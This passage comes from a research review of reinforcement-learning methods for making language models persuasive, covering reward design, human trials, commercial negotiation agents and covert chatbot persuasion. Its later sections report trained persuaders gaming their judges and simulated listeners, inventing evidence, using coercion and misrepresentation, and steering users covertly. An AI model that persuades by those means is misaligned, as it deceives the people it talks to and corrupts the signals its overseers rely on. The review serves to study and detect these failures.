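| 2. Figures from the accounts | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 1.03 |
| 3. Guilt trip | −0.2 | −0.05 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 4. Apology and fuller answer | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 5. How to donate | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 6. Request for a decision | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The turn rewards add up to 0.60. The guilt trip has the only negative reward, but its combined advantage is positive and higher than that of the explanation of how to donate, because it also gets credit for the recovery in the fourth turn. Giving a guilt trip that credit is wrong, though it would be right if the third message had been an awkward question that made the fourth possible. Only comparison with many other conversations can correct the error.

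In practice, belief rarely rises this smoothly. About 83% of the probe readings were above 0.95 or below −0.95, so most of the reward goes to the one or two turns in which the listener switches from "no" to "yes". In one published conversation, a lab manager tries to persuade a professor to replicate a result before submitting it. The opening question received no reward, while a concrete 30-day plan two turns later received 0.716 of a total of about 1. Adding up later rewards gives the opening question a share of that gain.

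### How a turn reward can change the best policy

When the turn rewards in a conversation are added up, all the intermediate beliefs cancel:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t = \frac{B_T - B_0}{2}$$

In the example this is (0.6 + 0.6)/2 = 0.60. A persuader cannot earn more by prolonging the conversation, or by lowering belief and then restoring it. Other turn rewards do not prevent this. *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026) rewards an agent for increases in its own belief in the correct answer and ignores decreases. That rule would give 0.65 for the charity listener, and a persuader could earn more by repeatedly unsettling the listener and then reassuring them.

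Adding rewards to guide learning is called *shaping*. A well-known 1999 result shows that shaping leaves the best policy unchanged if the added rewards are differences in some measure of the state, called a potential, and the potential has the same value at every ending. PROBE-RPO does not meet the second condition, because some conversations end with a higher belief than others.

For example, suppose one persuader earns an average final reward of 1.0 and leaves listeners with a belief of 0.2, while another earns 0.9 and leaves them with a belief of 0.8. The first is better at getting decisions, but the second gains an extra $\lambda(0.8-0.2)/2 = 0.3\lambda$ from shaping, so it earns more in total whenever $\lambda$ is above one third.

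Designers could remove this bias by treating belief as 0 once the conversation ends. In the charity example, the last turn's reward would then be −0.25 instead of 0.05, and the total would be 0.30 for every conversation that starts from the same belief. Belief would serve only as a benchmark, so the conversation would have to end better for a message to a nearly convinced listener to earn the same credit as a message to a doubtful one. PROBE-RPO acknowledges the bias and relies on the final reward and a moderate $\lambda$ to limit it.

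### What PROBE-RPO gained

They trained a 4-billion-parameter persuader in groups of four conversations of up to six turns. They then tested it on 120 new scenarios, in areas such as health, finance and work, with up to ten turns. These are the percentages of conversations that ended in each way:

| Training reward | Full acceptance | Conditional acceptance | No decision | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
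| None (untrained model) | 5.0 | 25.0 | 65.8 | 4.2 |
| Decision only | 24.2 | 18.3 | 49.2 | 8.3 |
| Decision and strategy score | 35.8 | 20.8 | 39.2 | 4.2 |
| Process reward only | 19.2 | 37.5 | 35.8 | 7.5 |
| All three, λ = 0.5 | 52.5 | 20.8 | 17.5 | 9.2 |
| All three, λ = 1 | 30.0 | 34.2 | 28.3 | 7.5 |

The best version with a process reward achieved full acceptance in 52.5% of conversations, compared with 35.8% for the best version without one. Claude Haiku 4.5, the strongest model that the researchers only prompted, achieved 25.8%. The gain came from listeners who would otherwise have remained undecided, and refusals also rose, from 4.2% to 9.2%.

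Part of the explanation is that the process reward gave GRPO a training signal even when all four conversations in a group had the same final reward. Without it, 21% of groups had identical final rewards and so provided no training signal, and this share reached about 35% late in training. With $\lambda = 0.5$, only 10% of groups had identical final rewards, and differences in belief still provided a signal in most of those.

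A gap of 16.7 points is larger than sampling error would usually produce, even with only 120 scenarios. However, the researchers trained each version only once and reported its best result on the test scenarios. The version without a process reward was also still improving, from 21.7% after 60 training steps to 35.8% after 80, the last point they tested. Some of the gap may therefore reflect faster learning, and more training might have narrowed it.

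The two versions that weight belief more heavily show how shaping can train a policy to pursue something other than the goal. With $\lambda = 1$, the persuader produced the same average listener belief as the best version (0.67) but got full acceptance much less often. The process reward barely distinguishes full from conditional acceptance, because a listener that accepts with a condition has already changed its mind. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the weighted process reward averaged 0.48 for full acceptance and 0.46 for conditional acceptance.

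The researchers then examined which kinds of message were linked to each reward. Messages that spelled out who would do what, and when, had the strongest link with acceptance, raising it by 16 percentage points, but scored worst on the process reward. Open questions about the listener's concerns scored best on the process reward but had no significant link with acceptance. A persuader rewarded too heavily for belief therefore learns to make the listener feel understood and neglects the practical details that lead to a decision.

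Of the three weights tested (0, 0.5 and 1), $\lambda = 1$ produced the highest acceptance rate in training but the lowest on new scenarios. Choosing the weight therefore requires separate test conversations. A purely verifiable reward avoids this step because it has no proxy to weigh against the goal.

The trained persuader asked an open question in about 80% of its first messages, then moved on to plans and requests for a decision. The prompt given to every persuader advised it to diagnose the listener's concerns first, so training may mostly have taught the model to follow that advice well, even though the sequence looks like the long-range strategy that per-turn training cannot reward. The researchers did not test the same moves in a different order.

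Success also depended on the listener. On 60 of the scenarios, the rate of full acceptance was 52% with the listener used in training, 75% with GPT-5.6 Luna and 45% with Claude Haiku 4.5. The trained persuader did better than the prompted ones with all three listeners, so it had not only learned to exploit the weaknesses of the one it trained with. However, all three were language models, and the researchers did not test the persuader on people.

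Designers also could not use the same reward with people. The probes take little time (about 14% of the time the listener takes to write a reply) because software can copy the simulated listener, question the copy and delete it. A person would remember the questions, and being asked after every message whether the persuader is persuasive could easily change the rest of the conversation. Designers could, however, use agreement ratings like those Moore and colleagues collected to check whether a simulated listener's belief rises and falls at the same messages as a person's.

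## Testing the trained persuader on real people

Most of the persuaders described so far were trained by trying to persuade language models, and language models often judged the results too. To find out whether training makes a model more persuasive to people, researchers have to recruit new participants and randomly assign each one to the trained model or to the same model without the training.

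### What training added in the largest trial

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran the largest trial of this kind. In three experiments with 76,977 UK adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could stop after two turns and still be paid, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns on average.

In the second experiment, the researchers tested two ways of making a model more persuasive, separately and together, on the 8- and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1. One was imitation, or fine-tuning the model on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The other used the reward model described earlier, a version of GPT-4o trained on 56,283 conversations. At every turn, the persuader wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the participant received the one that the reward model predicted would change their belief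 the most.

The reward model added 2.32 points to an average effect of 7.3, an increase of about a third. It raised the small Llama's effect from about 6 points to about 9. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues point out that this made the small Llama at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Training the model to imitate the 9,000 most persuasive conversations added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. A likely reason for the small gain is that people's ratings vary much more than persuaders' skill does. If so, those conversations came largely from participants who were easy to persuade, and imitating the conversations would teach the model little about how to persuade people.

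The researchers also applied the reward model to models that had already been through their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok 3. It made no difference in the second experiment (−0.08 points) and added 0.80 points in the third, for a weighted average of 0.63.

### Choosing a reply and learning to write one

This method is *reranking*. The reward model changes which reply the participant reads, but the persuader's own probabilities stay the same, so there is no reinforcement learning update. If the effects of the replies that a model might write follow a bell curve, the expected gain from picking one of $k$ replies is

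$$\text{gain} = \rho\, s\, m_k$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the replies' true effects, $\rho$ is the correlation between the reward model's predictions and those effects, and $m_k$ is the average maximum of $k$ draws from a standard bell curve. For 12 replies, $m_k$ is 1.63. If $s$ is 1 point and $\rho$ is 0.5, picking the best-looking reply gains about 0.8 points. Doubling the number of replies to 24 raises $m_k$ only to 1.95, so twice the computing yields a fifth more.

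The formula also shows why reranking might help developer-trained models less. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies, which makes $s$ smaller and gives the reward model less variation to choose from. They compared only replies written under the same prompt, and expect larger gains from choosing among replies written under different prompts.

Reinforcement learning would instead use the reward model to update the persuader repeatedly. The persuader could eventually learn to write replies that the original model would produce once in a million attempts, whereas the best of 12 is typically a reply it would produce about once in 12. Training would also avoid the need to write 12 replies for each one sent, although it would exploit any errors in the reward model more heavily. The 2.32 points are therefore good evidence that human conversations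 can produce a useful reward, but they don't show how much a policy could learn from it.

### Information and strategy

The same trial compared ways of persuading by randomly assigning each conversation one of eight prompts. The basic prompt, which told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, moved attitudes by 8.34 points. A prompt to provide facts and evidence moved them by 10.60, the most of any prompt. Moral reframing, which presents a position in terms of the listener's own values, did worse than the basic prompt. So did deep canvassing, which relies on listening and exchanging personal experiences. These strategies may still work well for human persuaders, since people may find an AI less empathetic.

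To see why facts worked, the researchers counted the fact-checkable claims in each conversation, which they call *information density*. A newer GPT-4o, from March 2025, made more than 25 such claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts. Across the eight strategies, information density and persuasion correlated at 0.77, and each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of attitude change. The correlation is imprecise because there were only eight strategies, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99.

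The number of claims probably explains only a small part of what the reward model added. Reranking increased the Llama models' claims by 1.15 per conversation, which at 0.30 points per claim accounts for 0.35 of the 2.32 points. Either the reward model selected unusually persuasive claims or it selected for something else that mattered, and a reward that only counted facts would miss either one.

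Personalisation helped less than might be expected, adding 0.43 points on average and never more than 1 point. The researchers gave some persuaders the participant's initial rating and their explanation of it, and in some cases their age, party and other details. They also trained a reward model with access to this information. The persuader in *ToMAP* gained about 3 points on a similar scale from predictions of its listener's objections, but its listeners were language models. Personalisation may have added little with real people because a persuader can learn much of what it needs about a person from their replies.

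More persuasive versions also tended to be less accurate:

| Change | Effect on attitudes (points) | Change in share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model, open models | +2.32 | −2.22 |
| Imitation, open models | +0.26 | +4.89 |
| Information prompt | +2.29 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older one | +3.50 | −12.53 |

Overall, a language model rated 81% of the claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84). Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues also estimated that a persuader combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training would move attitudes by 15.9 points, and by 26.1 points among people who disagreed at the start. However, 30% of its claims would be inaccurate.

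The last row of the table is the strongest sign that training matters. The two versions of GPT-4o are thought to be the same size, yet they differ by more than the 1.59 points that the researchers' trend predicts for ten times as much pre-training compute. But OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell whether reinforcement learning was responsible. The one-month follow-up covered only GPT-4o without the reward model, so it is unclear how much of the extra 2.32 points would last.

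### A trained negotiator at work

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLM to be Persuasive*, trained a model with reinforcement learning and then tested it on people with money at stake. They work for Fliggy, Alibaba's online travel agency, whose agents contact hotel managers to negotiate room prices. The agent has to follow a set procedure, distinguish between several related prices and avoid promising too much.

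Their method, REPO, combines three rewards. The main one comes from a reward model trained on 6,632 examples of better and worse replies, most of them labelled by language experts or experienced negotiators. A language model judges tone, progress and compliance with the procedure. Simple text rules catch wrong figures, bad formatting and forbidden terms. The judge's and the rules' scores are added together and limited to between −100 and 100. If that total is $E$ and the reward model's score is $R_{\text{model}}$, the reward is

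$$R = R_{\text{model}} + |R_{\text{model}}|\,\frac{E}{100}$$

A reply that the reward model scores at 2 receives a final reward of 3 if $E$ is 50, and 0 if $E$ is −100. A reply scored at −2 receives −1 if $E$ is 50. The judge and the rules can double a score or cancel it, but they cannot make a positive score negative. This keeps training stable, but a reply that breaks a serious rule may lose only the reward it would otherwise have received. If the reward model scores a reply at 0, the judge and the rules have no effect.

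None of the three rewards measures whether a manager agreed to a new price. Like AI-Salesman, the policy learned to write replies that experts and a judge would approve of.

Three experts rated the results on 30 real conversations. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 3.43 out of 5 before training, 4.30 after training with GRPO and 4.63 after training with REPO. The REPO-trained model wrote at least one excellent reply in 20 of the conversations and the GRPO-trained model did so in 13, a difference that could be due to chance. GRPO had only three attempts per group, which makes the comparison noisy.

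Fliggy then ran a live test on 9,653 customer conversations. REPO reached agreement on 25.26% of price requests, compared with 19.32% for the company's existing system. The gain was far too large to be chance, and it brought the agent roughly level with human staff.

However, the existing system was an older, intent-driven one, which identifies what the customer wants and chooses its response accordingly. The company changed the underlying model and its training at the same time, so the gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone. A live comparison with the same model before reinforcement learning would have separated the two effects. Zeng, Chen and colleagues could not run one because the other versions did not meet the company's requirements for stability and compliance. Only REPO met them, which is some evidence in favour of its reward, but this concerns reliability more than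 persuasion.

Much of REPO's gain may also have come from getting more managers to respond, with only a slight improvement in persuading those who did. The share of managers who responded to the agent's first message rose from 46.72% with the old system to 58.86% with REPO. Dividing the success rate by the response rate gives 41% for the old system and 43% for REPO. This calculation is rough, because a single call can cover several price requests and the additional managers who responded may have been harder to persuade.

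### AI against expert persuaders

Ordinary commercial models can already be very persuasive without this kind of training. In trials released in June 2026, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with people. The models' only special preparation for changing attitudes was the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier trial.

The human persuaders had far more help. A tournament among 1,154 members of the public selected 87 of them. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. The canvassers came from a fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. In all of these groups, the best persuader won £1,000. These are the effects on attitudes compared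 with a neutral conversation:

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 debaters something like the feedback a policy gets in training. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the listener's view, practise against the AI and read what it would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they made 54% more factual claims per conversation, but their gain in persuasiveness (1.0 points) could be due to chance. Each debater had feedback from only about 20 conversations, and given the spread in ratings estimated earlier, an average over that many has a standard error of about 3.4 points. A debater could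 therefore hardly tell from the scores whether a new approach had worked.

Another condition limited the AI to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The debaters had written 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds, while the AI had written 294 words almost instantly. Under the limit, the AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, 95% interval −1.7 to 1.6).

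Factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Listeners' ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by nearly 12 points, although listeners found the AI more human. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation that information matters, because the researchers assigned the limit at random. However, the limit made messages both shorter and slower. The slower conversations had about as many turns as the others, so the shorter messages are the likelier cause.

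The AI also raised more money than human canvassers, in a set-up very close to the charity example. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 17.2 pence and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. The AI's effect was therefore 2.7 times as large, though the paper's abstract gives more than three times. The ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect starts at zero, but the AI's lead of 10.8 pence is clear (interval 6.4 to 15.1).

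For this task, the model was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. In the petition experiments, general facts about an issue had been the worst of eight strategies for getting signatures, so the kind of information seems to matter as well as the amount.

All the conversations were in writing, which favours a persuader that can produce 300 words in a second. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that human persuaders may do better by voice, on video or face to face.

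### Whether models still need training for dialogue

If a prompt is enough to beat world champion debaters, training a model specifically for persuasive dialogue may be unnecessary. The small gain from reranking developer-trained models also suggests this. A company that wants a more persuasive text chatbot would probably do better to start with a strong commercial model than to train a small one with the methods described so far.

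But the trials with experts did not include a persuader trained for the task, so they cannot show how much such training would add. A model that persuades better than people may still be far from the best possible persuader, just as a chess program that beats the world champion can still lose to a better program.

The models' developers had also trained them extensively after they learned to predict text, and the difference between the two versions of GPT-4o shows that this can change persuasiveness by several points. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had found the prompt by comparing eight of them in tens of thousands of conversations with people and taking the best, which is a crude way to optimise a policy without changing the model.

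Training for dialogue can help most where a persuader cannot win by writing more. When the AI was held to human length and speed, it only tied with the coached debaters. A text message or a spoken conversation has room for only a few claims, so it matters more which ones the persuader picks, what it asks and when it asks for a decision. Per-turn and long-range rewards are meant to teach these choices. The expert trials provide little evidence about them because they measured how persuasive large amounts of information can be.

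### Persuasion outside paid experiments

Participants in all these trials had agreed to have a conversation and were paid for it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. The experiment randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

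Eight weeks of covert persuasion shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points respectively. If the standard deviation of ratings was about 22 points, as in the UK experiments, the open conversation shifted attitudes by about 8 points on a 100-point scale. That is close to the 8.8 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues measured for GPT-4o, so their result does not seem to depend on their particular participants.

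The covert effect may be zero. With three equal groups and no adjustment for earlier views, its standard error would be about 0.044, so the true effect could also be as high as 0.12, which is still only a third of the open conversation's effect. The two effects may not have had the same time to fade, but if the open conversation's effect fell by 60% in a month, as in the UK, the remainder would still be about four times the covert estimate.

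The reason the covert chatbot had so little effect matters for training. Its arguments may have been less persuasive in the middle of another task. Alternatively, the policy may have seldom come up, so most people heard few arguments and a more skilful persuader would have made little difference. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force its users into an openly persuasive conversation.

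Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate two steps in persuasion: a person has to receive a message and then accept it. The average effect on everyone a campaign tries to reach is roughly

$$\text{average effect} = P(\text{conversation}) \times \text{effect of the conversation}$$

The trials measured how far a conversation moves the people who take part, and they were set up so that nearly everyone did. In real campaigns, the share who take part can be very small. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites a campaign in the 2026 US midterm elections that sent voters texts from an AI chatbot, to which only 1.7% responded. If a conversation moves those people by 10 points, the average effect over all the voters contacted is 0.17 points. Making the conversation 2.32 points more persuasive would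 add 0.04 points to that average, while doubling the response rate would add 0.17.

A persuader trained on conversations that have already started is not trained to start them. Designers could include everyone contacted and give a reward of 0 for each person who doesn't answer, but GRPO works poorly when successes are rare. At a response rate of 1.7%, about three quarters of groups of 16 attempts would contain no response.

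Tadepalli argues that success in studies has not translated into real-world persuasion. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements before the midterms. Republicans spent about 90% of this, yet polls in key races underestimated Democrats by about four points. None of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report on them scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Tadepalli's explanation is that study participants give the model their attention and probably hold their views loosely, while people elsewhere do neither.

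The low response rate is the strongest part of this argument. The election results are weaker evidence, since advertisements are not conversations, polls can be wrong for many reasons, and nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the advertisements. OpenAI's reports cover only operations that it discovered, and the first, from 2024, concerns much older models. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, makes the case more cautiously, arguing that it may be hard to turn the ability to persuade into real influence.

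There is evidence that persuasion by language models can work outside politics. About a quarter of REPO's price requests to hotel managers ended in agreement, although the managers had not signed up for an experiment. Hidden persuasion can also work when people are about to choose something anyway. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people used either a search engine or a chatbot to pick a book to receive, without being told that a fifth of the books were sponsored. Persuasion by the chatbot nearly tripled the share of people who picked a sponsored book, compared with the search engine. Someone looking for a book has asked for advice and may have no firm preference, whereas Kalla's participants were using a chatbot for other things and already had a view on the policy.

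Tadepalli regards persuasion as a rare case of a fuzzy skill where researchers can check whether progress on tests carries over to the real world. So far, it seems to carry over when people have a reason to listen. A test on paid participants can show that a trained persuader is better in conversation, but only a field trial can show how often people will talk to it.

### Learning from people's own decisions

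None of the persuaders described so far learned by reinforcement from how people responded to its own messages and then faced new people. NJFun did both in 2002, but its callers wanted information and a program could check the result. These systems come closest in persuasion:

| System | Source of the reward | Reinforcement learning | Result with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama with reranking | People's changes in attitude | No | 2.32 points more than without reranking |
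| REPO | Expert preferences, a judge and rules | Yes | 5.94 percentage points more agreements than a different system |
| Hindsight regeneration | Real donations and a model's estimates | Yes, from past and invented conversations | 5 cents more than the next best method, with 15 people |
| DiPS | Residents' recorded decisions to leave | Yes, from past conversations | 44 successes in 54 conversations, against 42 for the plain model |

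The clearest result comes from the one system that was not updated with reinforcement learning. The other three were, but their trials either were too small to detect a modest gain or compared the updated policy with a different kind of system.

Researchers could fill much of this gap with existing data. They could use the reward model of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues to train a copy of Llama with GRPO, then test it on new participants against a copy that uses the same reward model only to choose among its replies. Any difference would come from learning to write replies instead of choosing among them. Detecting a difference of one point would take about 3,600 people per persuader, or roughly £13,000 in payments to participants.

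The training itself would need further conversations with people. The reward model was trained on GPT-4o's messages, and its predictions would become less reliable as the policy's messages became less like those. Researchers would have to pause training at intervals, let the current version talk to new participants and compare the participants' ratings with the reward model's predictions.

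## How optimised persuasion goes wrong and how to detect it

As reinforcement learning moves a policy away from the messages its reward model was trained on, the policy can start to favour messages that the reward model scores too highly. Beyond some point, the reward keeps rising while the result it is meant to measure stalls or gets worse. Researchers call this *over-optimisation*.

### When more optimisation makes the result worse

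Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying people to judge every stage of training. They used a large reward model instead, which labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller reward models on these labels, then optimised a policy against the smaller models' scores. At every stage they could compare the score used in training (the *proxy* score) with the large model's score (the *gold* score).

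The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score peaked and then fell. When a proxy picked the best of $n$ responses, the gold score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the selected responses have moved from the policy's original responses. The constant $\alpha$ reflects how much the selection helps at first, and $\beta$ reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that benefit. For reinforcement learning, $\log d$ replaces the $d$ inside the brackets, and the curve also has a peak.

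Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2. Choosing among 12 replies, as Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues did, gives a gold score of 0.94. The score peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 replies and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. This makes their optimisation mild, so a reward model that works well when choosing among 12 replies may still fail under reinforcement learning.

A falling gold score suggests that the policy has reached responses that the proxy systematically overrates. Random errors that were unrelated to quality and followed a bell curve would not explain the fall, because choosing higher-scoring responses would then bring smaller gains than the proxy predicted, but never a loss.

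Designers often add a penalty for moving away from the original policy. Gao and colleagues found that this worked much like stopping training early, although the result may depend on their settings. More human data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that the possible gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

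where $M$ is the number of comparisons in the data and $K$ is the KL divergence that the designers allow. If the 56,283 conversations behind the persuasion reward model counted as comparisons, doubling them would raise the limit by only about 3%. The proof assumes that researchers choose what to compare without knowing anything about its quality. It does not cover going back to people for ratings of the policy's latest messages, which may be a better use of the money.

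### Pleasing the judge

Rubric rewards fail in the same way. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o-mini scoring its answers against rubrics. Every 20 steps, GPT-4o-mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much as GPT-4o-mini and played no part in training. The scores from both judges rose at first. Around step 240, Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% and began to fall, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

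The policy had learned shortcuts for satisfying the criteria. For example, opening every answer with a neat bulleted summary can earn credit for good organisation whatever the answer contains. Yang and colleagues therefore left a random 30% to 50% of the criteria out of the reward at each step, so that no shortcut was rewarded every time. This raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by up to 3 points in medicine and 7 in science. But it barely changed the peak scores, and stopping ordinary training early would have worked better. In science, ordinary training peaked at 67.5%, while the best version with omitted criteria averaged 57.4% late in training. However, designers need a second judge to know when to stop.

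In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) examined the criteria that the training judge newly credited a policy with meeting. They measured the share of these credits that a panel of three models not used in training unanimously rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% during training on medical questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. The judges made three kinds of mistake in roughly equal numbers: they gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion, read in something the answer had not stated, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific point. A judge of the charity persuader could make the third mistake by accepting a reply that mentions waste as an answer to a worry about waste.

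A better judge cannot make up for an incomplete rubric. After the policy was trained with the strong judge, models grading by the rubric rated it above the original policy, but models grading without the rubric still rated the original higher. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise.

Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require an outside judge. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its prompt, then measured the probability it assigned to the same answers without the rubric. This measure stopped improving at about the same time as the panel's scores. Designers can test such warning signs on a judge with a known fault. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) provides a testbed that plants biases in the judge for this purpose.

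### Exploiting one listener

A policy can also learn what works on one simulated listener. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) trained small models with GRPO to act as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey. A larger language model played a juror and rated its belief in conviction from 0 to 1 after each of three messages. The reward was essentially the change in that rating.

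After 100 training steps, the models increasingly used lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". A language-model juror may comply because it was trained to follow instructions, but a human juror would have no reason to. Similarly, the persuader in Moore and colleagues' study swayed a simulated listener by repeating a single sentence.

The sign of this failure is a large gain with the training listener and a much smaller one with other listeners. Testing on models from other developers can reveal the failure, but only if those models don't share the training listener's weakness. Chen and colleagues found that even the strongest model they tested agreed only slightly with people about what is persuasive, so the final check has to involve people.

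Such a check can also support the simulated result. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two 8-billion-parameter models write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people compared two versions of each text, and the model learned to imitate the winner. In the most elaborate method, it also learned to predict the audience's comments. One model trained this way wrote sales pitches that beat those of its untrained version in 55.9% of simulated comparisons and 56.2% of 925 comparisons by people. However, a choice between two product descriptions is much simpler to simulate than a change of mind over several turns.

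### Invented evidence

A persuader that can invent facts can produce one to fit any objection, and a reward for belief alone does not discourage this. When Wei and colleagues trained their 4-billion-parameter model against a stubborn juror, invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. The juror's belief started at 0.1 and ended at 0.96 on average. Training against this juror led to false information in nearly every conversation, compared with 73% when the juror started out neutral. Designers may want a resistant practice partner for realism, but it also increases the incentive to invent facts.

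Wei and colleagues compared strategies across 8,800 conversations, adjusting for the case and the set-up. False information, misrepresentation and coercion were among the strategies most strongly linked to the juror's final belief, but logical appeals also had a positive link. The reward did not distinguish logical appeals from the other three. *Learning to Persuade Exposes How Easily LLMs Abandon Correct Beliefs* (Bozdag, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that optimised persuaders turned to invented authority.

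El and Zou also report more falsehoods after training, but their headline percentages are easy to misread. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The 14.0% is also a relative increase. The share of deceptive pitches rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, or from about 23 to 27 in 1,024, which could be chance. The rise in disinformation is much clearer in one model's social media posts, where it went from 1.66% to 4.79%. In the other model's posts, disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

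This failure appears in the data as a growing number of claims with no source. Such claims were easy to find in the Old Bailey experiment because each case came with a fixed list of evidence. The charity persuader's claims could be checked against the accounts in the same way. Designers can also compare how often a persuader succeeds with strong and weak cases. An honest persuader should do better when the evidence is better, so equal success with both is suspicious.

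Asking the persuader whether its claims are true is a weaker check. When Wei and colleagues did this, models from later in training accepted more of the invented claims as true, and all models made more mistakes when asked in the middle of the trial. Some inventions therefore seem to be errors rather than deliberate deception. But teaching the models to recognise invented claims with near-perfect accuracy hardly changed their misconduct.

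### Why a truth check covers only part of the task

Requiring accuracy can help a great deal. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory that they were unsure about with a language model. The model argued at random either for or against the theory. Three of the four experiments used versions of GPT-4o, with these changes in belief on a 100-point scale:

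| Version of GPT-4o | Rise in belief when arguing for | Fall in belief when arguing against | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Instructed to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |

The instruction cut the rise in belief by roughly two thirds and had little effect on arguments against the theories. Part of the reduction came from the 15% of conversations in which the model did not argue for the theory as instructed, and often argued against it. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. When the model did argue for the theory, belief rose 64% as much as with the standard version. A truth constraint would probably reduce persuasion less for a charity appeal or a political opinion, because the conclusion itself is not false and the model would not have to abandon it.

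The effect that remained came largely from true statements. Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the constrained model raised belief by 5.1 points. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that would have explained them. A charity persuader could do the same by quoting spending figures only from the charity's one good year.

A fact-checker can test each claim, which makes the factual accuracy part of the reward close to verifiable. It cannot easily test what the persuader left out or what impression the claims create together, and it does not measure persuasion. A policy can also pass the check by making no factual claims.

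Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, get closer to the overall impression by measuring what the listener believes. Their score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\big(\lVert \phi - b_n \rVert - \lVert \phi - b_0 \rVert\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a list of facts, $b_0$ and $b_n$ are the listener's beliefs about them before and after the conversation, and $n$ is the number of messages from the speaker. Suppose a house has no garage, and the buyer's belief that it has one rises from 0.5 to 0.9 after the seller praises its "space for everything". The distance from the truth has grown by 0.4, although the seller never mentioned a garage. Across 60 conversations, this score matched people's ratings of deception better than four other measures did (a correlation of 0.79, against 0.74 for the next best).

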